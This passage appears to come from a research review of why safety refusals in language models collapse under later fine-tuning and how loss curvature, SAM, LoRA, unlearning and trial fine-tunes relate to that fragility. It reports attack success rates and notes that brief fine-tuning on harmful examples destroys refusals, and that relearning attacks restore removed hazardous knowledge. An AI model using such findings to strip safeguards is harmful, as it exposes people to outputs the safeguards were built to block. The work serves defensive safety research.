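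They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, either updating all the weights or using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A judge model scored the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the results.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
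|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of chats | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 arithmetic problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on the same 100 arithmetic problems made Qwen much more harmful but hardly affected Llama. The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but with LoRA, Llama's harmfulness scores were no higher after training on the chat summaries or the arithmetic than before. In these experiments, fine-tuning often, but not always, made models less safe.

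An overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, was computed for each fine-tuned model to test whether geometry explained the differences. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, which raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 although its overlap score looked benign. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

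These results support the idea that a few directions matter for refusals. They do not test the fourth-power law, because Max Springer and colleagues did not track how the damage grew over time and found that calculating how the path bends would take too much computing power.

### Lower curvature without lasting refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety training reduced the models' curvature. They gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned every version on ordinary instructions. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over two seeds.

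| Model and extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | After 100 ordinary examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how long refusals would last. The copies with 256 extra safety examples started at 0% but ended up worse than the models without any. The result was not limited to supervised safety training, since a Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO went from 0% to 67% after 100 ordinary examples.

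Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix separately for each block of weights and used its largest eigenvalue as the measure of that block's sharpness. As in the other account, a few directions dominated, with the top one accounting for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. But safety training had lowered the curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the last layer's curvature rose only 1.2-fold.

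The models' refusals collapsed under later fine-tuning, even though safety training had left the models much flatter than before. Low curvature at the starting point, at least by this measure, did not ensure durability. A developer who relied on that measurement could reasonably have overestimated how well the refusals would survive.

Both findings could be true under the other account's formula, λγ²t⁴/8. A hundredfold fall in λ is offset if γ is ten times as large, or if fine-tuning lasts about 3.2 times as long. Curvature can also rise during fine-tuning, as it did in the last layer, and Max Springer and colleagues argue that treating F as fixed is a mistake. But they did not compare models before and after safety training, and neither group measured γ, so this is only a possible explanation.

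### What the flatness might mean

The hundredfold drop may also be partly due to how Guo and colleagues measured curvature. They computed it from the gradients of the log-probability of refusals, using prompts and refusals from their own safety-training set. These gradients shrink as a model learns to give those refusals. If a model can only refuse, with probability p, or comply, the gradient of ln p with respect to the score for refusing is 1 − p, and the curvature estimate is its square. If training raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, the estimate falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the exact Fisher value, p(1 − p), falls only about ninefold.

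Fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely would raise the curvature estimate again, so the rise in the last layer could be an effect of lost refusals as well as a cause. But this would not explain why curvature kept falling in the middle layers, so the last-layer change probably reflects something more specific.

Another reason for caution is that curvature describes how probabilities change, while a safety test counts whole answers as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of several models. Test scores, including refusal rates, stayed almost constant up to some noise level and then collapsed, while measures based on probabilities changed smoothly. A refusal rate can therefore stay at 100% while the probability of each refusal is falling.

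They also found that the direction of the change mattered greatly. In Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left safety intact at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. But they also found a direction in which a very small change to the weights destroyed it. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions fell between these two cases.

Chen, Wei and colleagues proved a limit on the damage from any fine-tuning, whatever its direction. If noise with standard deviation σ leaves a model's score almost unchanged, then moving the weights a distance ‖Δ‖ lowers the score of the noisy model by at most

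‖Δ‖ / (σ√(2π)).

Scores here run from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, σ was 0.003, so the limit allows a complete loss of safety once the weights have moved about 0.0075 in total. Random noise with σ = 0.003 in each of the 7 billion weights moves the model about 250 units, more than 30,000 times as far. The limit is valid but too loose to reassure a developer, and it shows that robustness to random noise guarantees little about changes in the worst direction.

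### Recovery with a few safety examples

Guo and colleagues found that restoring refusals after fine-tuning took very little data, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the models knew about harmful requests. Ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a fixed apology, which contains no information about which requests are harmful, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256 examples.

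They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but that this no longer leads it to refuse, and that the link fails near the output. When they computed the next-word scores implied by each layer, the scores of words typical of refusals still rose in the fine-tuned model, but those of words typical of compliance rose more.

Another test copied internal activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying those of the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the final layer's output directly determines the next-word scores, so copying it would restore almost all of that preference no matter where the fault was. The recovery results are better evidence than this figure.

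*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) also argues that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. They mapped the loss around Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature differed by only 1.46% for harmful text, compared with 20.37% for general instructions. Their restoration method, which uses curvature to raise the loss on harmful text while protecting the new task, reduced harmful responses to 0–3% in three models. But their maps measure how probable harmful text is and don't show whether the model refuses. A model could assign the same low probability to the same texts before and after fine-tuning and still respond to them differently.

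Easy recovery helps a customer who wants a safe model and knows that something has broken. It doesn't make the original refusals durable, and Guo and colleagues did not report whether the repaired models would stay safe after another round of fine-tuning. In two of their eight tests after 5,000 examples, the repair also lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by more than 10 points.

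### LoRA and adaptive SAM

Guo and colleagues also tried to make the ordinary fine-tuning gentler with LoRA and, separately, with adaptive SAM, a version of SAM that scales its perturbations to the size of the weights. These are the results for the copies with 10,000 safety examples.

| Model and method | Attack success after 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% |
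| Llama, adaptive SAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama, LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen, adaptive SAM | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The two methods generally helped less as the dataset grew from 100 to 5,000 examples. LoRA's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank in all six model versions. Adaptive SAM's shrank in five, disappearing in one Qwen version, but stayed at about 18 points in the Llama version in the table. The paper's conclusion that both methods prevent early collapse but fail at larger scale is therefore too strong.

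The quadratic estimate ½κ‖Δ‖² suggests why protection would weaken with longer fine-tuning. A flatter region lowers the curvature κ by some factor, but the distance ‖Δ‖ keeps growing as training continues. If SAM halves κ, a 41% increase in ‖Δ‖ cancels the benefit. LoRA restricts which changes are possible, but enough training can still cause damage within those limits.

LoRA may have protected refusals partly because it simply changed the model less overall. After 5,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning had reduced Llama's MMLU score to about 28%, little better than guessing, while with LoRA it stayed at 63%. Guo and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal performance on the new instructions, so it is unclear how much of the protection depended on learning less.

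### How much safety data a model has seen

Adaptive SAM and LoRA require the customer's cooperation. A developer who releases a model's weights can only prepare the model beforehand, for example by giving it more safety training. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train copies of Llama-2-7B on 22,500 to 65,600 preference examples, then fine-tuned each copy on grade-school mathematics. Before fine-tuning, every copy had an attack success rate of 0% or 1%. Afterwards, according to the main text, the rate was 33% for the copy trained on the least safety data and 15% for the copy trained on the most.

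The paper's figures are inconsistent, however. An appendix table gives 53% for the smallest dataset, and another comparison gives 47% and 11% for the smallest and largest. The benefit of more data appears in every version, but its size is uncertain. Each rate also comes from only 100 harmful requests, so a rate of 33% has a standard error of almost 5 points.

Tests with other fine-tuning data and with Mistral-7B were less consistent.

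| Model and fine-tuning data | Attack success, 22,500 safety examples | 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mathematics | 47% | 11% |
| Llama-2, ordinary instructions | 69% | 32% |
| Llama-2, adversarial examples | 69% | 84% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral, ordinary instructions | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral, adversarial examples | 48% | 37% |

More safety data helped in four of the six cases and was followed by worse results in two. Guo and colleagues found that copies trained on 10,000 safety examples held up better than those trained on 256 after fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen ordinary examples, though by as little as 5 points. In Llama, that advantage disappeared when they picked ordinary examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety. The two copies were about equal under one selection method, and the copy with 10,000 safety examples did 9 points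 worse under another. More safety training is therefore a reasonable but unreliable precaution. More data also meant more training steps, so these experiments don't show whether the variety of the examples mattered or only how far the weights had moved.

### Moving further in the safe direction

Perin and colleagues also tested the effect of distance without any extra training. They took the weight change from safety training, kept its few strongest directions, and added that part to the model again, multiplied by 1.25. In the Llama-2 model trained on the most safety data, this reduced attack success from 32% to 9% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on a second instruction dataset. It gave no benefit at the highest learning rate they tried for fine-tuning on mathematics.

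They explain that the original model sits in a narrow valley and the altered one in a flatter zone. But their map shows the attack success rate, not the loss, so "flat" here means the rate stays near zero over a wide area. The altered model may just be farther from the boundary between refusing and complying. *AsFT* (2025) similarly reports that moving a model's weights along the direction of safety training keeps it safe, while moving them at right angles to it quickly damages safety. Distance from a boundary and low curvature protect a model in different ways, and a developer could change one without changing the other. Before any fine-tuning, the alteration lowered Llama-2's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5, and Mistral needed a smaller multiplier to avoid producing nonsense.

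The appendix of *LoX* contains some of the few published figures on how much fine-tuning results vary in safety-trained models. Perin and colleagues repeated the adversarial fine-tuning three times for each model.

| Model with 65,600 safety examples | Attack success in three runs | Average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 85%, 78%, 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Llama-2, altered | 12%, 38%, 77% | 42% | 33 |
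| Mistral, original | 68%, 0%, 42% | 37% | 34 |
| Mistral, altered | 0%, 3%, 7% | 3% | 4 |

The altered Llama-2 was safer on average but much less predictable. One would expect this pattern near a threshold, where the fine-tuning is barely strong enough to break a model's refusals. With three runs per model, the standard deviations are rough, but a gap between 12% and 77% is hard to dismiss. A defence that moves a model from certain failure to occasional failure can reduce the shift while increasing the spread.

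### Sharpness-aware unlearning

None of these comparisons isolates flatness in the model a developer releases, but an experiment on unlearning comes closer. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, and later fine-tuning on a little of the removed material often brings it back. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied SAM during unlearning. At each step, they looked for the small weight change that would best undo the unlearning, then trained the model to withstand it.

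The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. Lower scores mean that more of the knowledge stayed hidden.

| Later fine-tuning on removed material | Score after ordinary unlearning | Score after unlearning with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
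| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

Before fine-tuning, the knowledge was equally well hidden in both models, and their general knowledge was similar, with MMLU scores of 44% and 42%. Their training differed only in the use of SAM, and the results are averages over five random selections of the material. The comparison is good evidence that training for flatness can make a safety measure last longer. As with adaptive SAM in the refusal experiments, the benefit shrank with more data, from 13 points at 20 examples to 8 at 60. But more passes over the same 20 examples widened the gap to 22 points.

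Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned on unrelated news, mathematics and film reviews, and SAM again preserved more of the unlearning. Other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging weights over training, also helped, though usually less. The result is less certain to extend to refusals, because a model that refuses usually still has the knowledge that unlearning is meant to make inaccessible.

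### Gentler fine-tuning settings

The settings used in later fine-tuning could explain much of the damage in these studies. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimisation choices cause the loss of refusals more than any unavoidable conflict between fine-tuning and safety does. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions, adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches averaged before each update reduced the attack success rate from about 16% to under 5%. In one comparison, a lower learning rate with more passes through the data reduced attack success from 15.6% to 8.6%, with a similar or better score on a general helpfulness test.

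They lowered it further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights:

average at step t = m × (average at step t − 1) + (1 − m) × (weights at step t),

where m is between 0 and 1. The average starts at the original safe model, so it follows the fine-tuned weights with a delay and stays closer to where they began. With m = 0.9, for example, the original model still has a weight of about 35% after ten steps.

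Kim and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 0.00005, refusals collapsed early and did not recover with further training. Guo and colleagues used the same rate for their ordinary fine-tuning, and it did a lot of other damage. After only 100 examples, the MMLU score of the Llama model with the most safety training fell from 63% to 47%. The rise to 85.7% in a related copy therefore shows that benign data can have this effect under harsh settings, but not that it always will. However, the two studies used different models, and Kim and colleagues' keyword test can miss harmful answers because it counts any answer containing a typical refusal phrase as safe.

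The data also mattered. On Orca, a third instruction dataset, attack success stayed below 0.2% without special care. According to *AsFT*, two defences that mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful answers increased quickly outside it.

These findings fit the curvature account, in which the damage grows with the distance the weights move. They also make studies hard to compare, because a model that looks fragile in one paper may have been fine-tuned with a learning rate four times higher than the one used in another.

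### The missing link to pretraining

No published experiment appears to vary the learning rate, decay or length of pretraining and then measure how long the effects of safety training last. The claim that a flatter pretrained model will keep its refusals longer is an inference from separate findings about pretraining and about safety training.

Chen, Wei and colleagues came closest to running such a test on a safety-trained model. They pretrained a 127-million-parameter model while adding random noise to its weights at every step, so that it learned to perform well even when its weights changed slightly. When they later fine-tuned it on instructions, it lost less of its general ability than models pretrained in the ordinary way or with SAM. But it had no safety training before fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test whether trained refusals survive. They also report that the region of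 weights in which a model keeps its abilities widens as pretraining goes on. This contrasts with the finding that small models become more sensitive to noise with longer pretraining, and a study of refusals would also have to address this disagreement.

The inference could fail at the safety-training stage. If safety training changes the relevant curvature a hundredfold, it may erase any advantage from the pretraining learning rate. Pretraining can still affect how long refusals last, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found, but they varied the data late in pretraining, not the optimiser's settings.

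A direct test would involve pretraining several models at different peak learning rates, with and without decay, and giving them all the same safety training. Researchers would then fine-tune each model on the same harmless data and compare attack success rates at equal performance on the new task. They would need many seeds for each model to measure predictability as well as average damage.

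## Measurements that might forecast sensitivity before fine-tuning

A developer with several finished checkpoints has to measure them directly to find out which are fragile, ideally with less compute than it would take to fine-tune each one many times. The developer cannot pretrain them again to find out which settings made them fragile, and training logs are little help, since even the gradient norm was almost useless for predicting K2-Horizon's loss spikes.

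### Pretraining loss

Developers know a model's pretraining loss, or its perplexity, before they fine-tune it. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity predicts performance after fine-tuning. They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model that differed in training objective, data mix and filtering, then fine-tuned each on three kinds of task. They compared the variants' scores in all 1,225 possible pairs. Predicting that the variant with lower perplexity would score higher was wrong more than 60% of the time, which is worse than chance.

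This is probably partly because some variants had learned to fill gaps in a text, while the usual perplexity measures next-token prediction. Perplexity on gap-filling correctly predicted the better model in 61–70% of pairs. The best single indicator, a score on questions with supporting documents and a few worked examples in the prompt, was correct in 70–77%. A classifier that combined five indicators was still wrong on about a quarter of pairs.

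These results concern how well a model learns a new task, not how much it forgets, and Zeng and colleagues did not vary the learning rate. But in experiments by Watts and colleagues, pretraining loss was also a poor guide to forgetting, as the best base model did not forget the least.

### Critical sharpness

Curvature is a more promising indicator. The usual algorithms for computing sharpness multiply the Hessian by a vector up to hundreds of times, and the fast attention code that developers use for training often cannot compute the second derivatives this requires. Kalra and colleagues instead measure critical sharpness, which needs no second derivatives. Given the direction Δθ in which the optimiser is about to move the weights, they look for the smallest learning rate at which that step would raise the loss:

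η_c = the smallest η for which L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ), and λ_c = 2/η_c.

The search works as follows:

1. Compute the loss at the current weights, and the update direction.
2. Guess a learning rate, try the step and compute the new loss.
3. If the loss fell, keep doubling the rate until it rises. If it rose, keep halving the rate until it falls. The critical rate lies between the last two values.
4. Test the midpoint and keep the half of the interval that contains the critical rate. Repeat until the two ends are within about 6% of each other.
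5. Take the middle of the interval as η_c.

Suppose the loss falls at a learning rate of 0.0004 and rises at 0.0008. The search then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the loss falls at 0.0006, rises at 0.0007, and falls at 0.00065 and 0.000675, then η_c is between 0.000675 and 0.0007, or about 0.00069, and the critical sharpness, 2/η_c, is about 2,900. Each trial takes one forward pass, which computes the loss without a gradient. During training, the previous estimate is a good first guess, so the whole search takes five or six passes.

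For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

λ_c = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. In the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, it is 20 if the gradient points along the steep direction, but only 10.5 if the gradient has equal components in both. A low value therefore does not rule out a very sharp direction that the current update hardly uses. In a small image classifier trained on full batches, ordinary sharpness climbed steadily from early on, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant for a while and then jumped to the edge of stability.

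The two measures agreed better in a language model with about 100 million parameters. Both fell during warmup, levelled off while the learning rate was constant, and rose when it decayed. In the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness dropped quickly at first and then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. This fits the theory that learning-rate decay lets sharpness rise, although the token count was also rising. Kalra and colleagues did not test whether checkpoints with higher critical sharpness forgot more when fine-tuned.

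Measuring critical sharpness can also take more computation than "five or six forward passes" suggests. The OLMo-2 checkpoints came without Adam's running averages, so the researchers rebuilt these over 100 steps without changing the weights, then averaged their measurements over 100 more. Each step used about 65,000 tokens. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, measuring one checkpoint took about as much computation as training on 25 million tokens. The fine-tuning runs of Watts and colleagues used at most 10 million. A developer can measure critical sharpness during training with little extra computation, but for an outsider, measuring a released checkpoint could take as much computation as fine-tuning it.

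### Measuring one task while training on another

The relative version of critical sharpness is more relevant to forgetting. It takes the update direction from the fine-tuning loss and finds the smallest step in that direction at which a different loss, such as the pretraining loss, starts to rise.

Kalra and colleagues measured relative sharpness in OLMo-2 7B at the end of pretraining, using updates computed from different mixes of web text and mathematics. When the mix was mostly mathematics, relative sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks, so even a small step would have raised the pretraining loss. Adding web text to the mix lowered this sharpness, but when the mix was almost all web text, mathematics and MMLU became the most sensitive. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, where the model could take the largest step without raising any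 of the losses.

They then trained the model on a billion tokens at a range of data mixes and learning rates. The best compromise between grade-school mathematics and MMLU came at about 60% web text and a learning rate of 0.00003, close to the forecast. Mathematics scores improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but MMLU scores were worse there. The experiment supports using the measure to choose a data mix for one checkpoint, but it is only one success.

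A high relative sharpness does not always mean high curvature. For small steps, it is approximately

ΔθᵀH₁Δθ / Δθᵀg₁,

where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss that the developer wants to protect. If the numerator is 10, relative sharpness is 10 when Δθᵀg₁ is 1 and 100 when it is 0.1. The second update meets the same curvature but does less to improve the protected task. If an update raises the protected loss from the very start, η_c is zero and the relative sharpness is infinite, however slight the damage. The measure indicates when harm begins, and a developer still has to find out how bad it gets.

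### Random noise compared with update directions

Adding noise to the weights is simpler, because it needs neither a gradient nor fine-tuning data.

| | Noise test | Critical sharpness | Relative critical sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Weights and some text | Also a gradient and the optimiser's state | Also the fine-tuning data |
| Forward passes per batch | One per noise sample, plus one without noise | Five or six | Five or six for each protected task |
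| Direction | Average over all directions | Next training update | Next fine-tuning update |
| What it can miss | A few very harmful directions | Sharp directions the update does not use | Changes after the first step |

The noise test has the better record for comparing base models. In the 60-million-parameter models of Watts and colleagues, the changes that reduced forgetting (higher peak learning rates, shorter decay and SAM) also reduced the damage from random noise. In SmolLM3, the noise measure that Rofin and colleagues used rose at the same point as forgetting. However, Watts and colleagues write that such measures are "still proxies" and that finding a test that predicts robustness more directly is an open problem.

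A noise test's main weakness is that it gives the same forecast for every kind of fine-tuning. In their study of basins in the loss landscape, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did more damage than noise. They also moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B towards those of two other fine-tuned versions. Moving them towards the official version for longer texts had much the same effect as random noise. Moving them towards a version trained on harmful examples for just ten steps made safety collapse but left mathematics and coding intact. A noise test is therefore a particularly weak guide to refusals. Safety curvature may be no better, since refusals still collapsed in models that safety training had made much flatter.

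### Flatness and retained general ability

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested how flatness relates to behaviour on four tasks from business customers. They measured flatness by the trace of the Fisher information, which is the average squared length of the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability. Computing it took 64 backward passes, four for each of 16 texts.

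Across nine base models without fine-tuning, a lower trace per parameter went with better answers. The rank correlation was −0.90, compared with −0.35 for loss. But larger models also had lower traces, and the correlation weakened to about −0.15 after adjusting for size. Comparing models of different sizes this way may therefore mostly measure size.

They then examined 220 fine-tuned versions of two models with about 8 billion parameters, trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. Within each combination of model and tuning method, lower validation loss went with better task performance (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88). The trace predicted performance less well in every group, and in one group its correlation had the wrong sign. Among pairs with almost equal loss, the flatter version did better 57–77% of the time, so flatness may add a little information, but not enough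 to help choose a learning rate or batch size.

Flatness was more informative about what the models retained, which O'Neill and colleagues measured with IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. They compared AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Muon produced a flatter model on all four tasks, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. Its models also scored higher on IFEval in all four cases, by 9 points on average, and performed about as well as AdamW's on the customers' tasks. Across the eight models, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with IFEval, compared with −0.36 for loss.

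With eight models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and the optimisers may differ in other ways that affect forgetting. When the number of passes through the data varied instead, the correlation at equal loss was only −0.19. In those runs, sharper models also tended to do better on the task they had trained on. The result fits the evidence that flatness protects older abilities, but the researchers measured flatness after fine-tuning, so they did not show that a developer could have used the base model to forecast the loss of general ability.

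### Early exposure to post-training data

Most developers judge a checkpoint by its test scores, and two models with the same scores can differ greatly in how well they withstand further training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, demonstrated this with a three-stage experiment:

1. Pretrain a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text. Mix in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a collection of texts about music.
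2. Post-train every model on the whole music collection until its loss on music stops improving.
3. Fine-tune on texts about chemistry, as a customer might, and measure the loss on music again.

The experiments used music collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. After the second stage, the loss on music was almost the same whatever share of the music was included in pretraining. After the third stage, the models pretrained on more of it had forgotten less.

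These models had also seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with exactly one pass over the collection. With 300 million tokens and a 25% early share, for example, they used 75 million in pretraining and 225 million in post-training. Saving all of the music for post-training gave the best score immediately afterwards, but some early exposure gave a better score after fine-tuning on chemistry. They conclude that the best split lies at neither extreme. They also report that retention improved consistently as the early share increased, so the evidence for some early exposure is firmer than for any particular percentage.

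Early exposure also helped with three other data combinations at this size. At one billion parameters, it helped with music and the Tülu-3 instructions, but did not noticeably change how well the model retained FLAN, another instruction dataset, at a given fine-tuning loss.

Their explanation uses a linear network. With early exposure, the network develops some features that only music uses. Chemistry texts do not activate these features, so later fine-tuning does not change them. Without early exposure, those features stay at zero even during post-training, and the network learns about music by altering features that chemistry also uses. Fine-tuning then overwrites these shared features. Before the customer's fine-tuning, both networks may predict music equally well, so a test based only on their answers cannot show which one is fragile, even with more questions of the same kind.

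Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of OLMo-2 7B on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 earlier training examples. Among examples that this version had predicted equally well before fine-tuning, it forgot those the base model had also predicted well about a quarter as much as the others. A developer could therefore use the base model's loss on each post-training example to find the behaviours most at risk. This evidence is correlational, and it compares examples within one model rather than whole checkpoints.

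### A trial fine-tune with several seeds

The most direct test is to fine-tune copies of the checkpoint on data like the customer's, using several seeds, and measure abilities and refusals before and after. This moves the weights in a realistic direction and includes the effects of training beyond the first step.

A trial can be short if the aim is only to rank checkpoints. When Feng and colleagues compared five ways of preparing a one-billion-parameter model, the ranking after 6% of fine-tuning matched the final ranking. They checked this for one combination of datasets.

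The number of seeds matters more. On RTE, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much variation and five runs per checkpoint, a difference in average score must be at least about 9 points to have a 90% chance of being detected. Detecting a doubling of the standard deviation would take about 23 runs per checkpoint. The usual error bars reflect only the choice of test questions, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance those bars capture. If the two are independent, an error bar that covers both is about 1.7 times as wide.

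The original developer can afford the training. Running 23 seeds at each of three learning rates, with 10 million tokens per run, takes 690 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the 4 trillion used to pretrain OLMo-2 7B. Testing the 69 fine-tuned models could easily cost more than training them, especially if people have to judge the answers.

Even a trial of this size can miss rare failures. If fine-tuning goes badly with 5% of seeds, 23 runs will all look fine 31% of the time. The trial is also weak evidence about settings outside its range. In the LoRA runs of O'Neill and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.001 worked well in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but every unstable run used 0.003. In one of their fully fine-tuned models, the IFEval score was 73% after two passes through the data and 34% after eight.

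The developer also has to guess what data customers will use. A trial fine-tuning run on customer-support conversations would not show how ten steps on harmful examples can change the same checkpoint.
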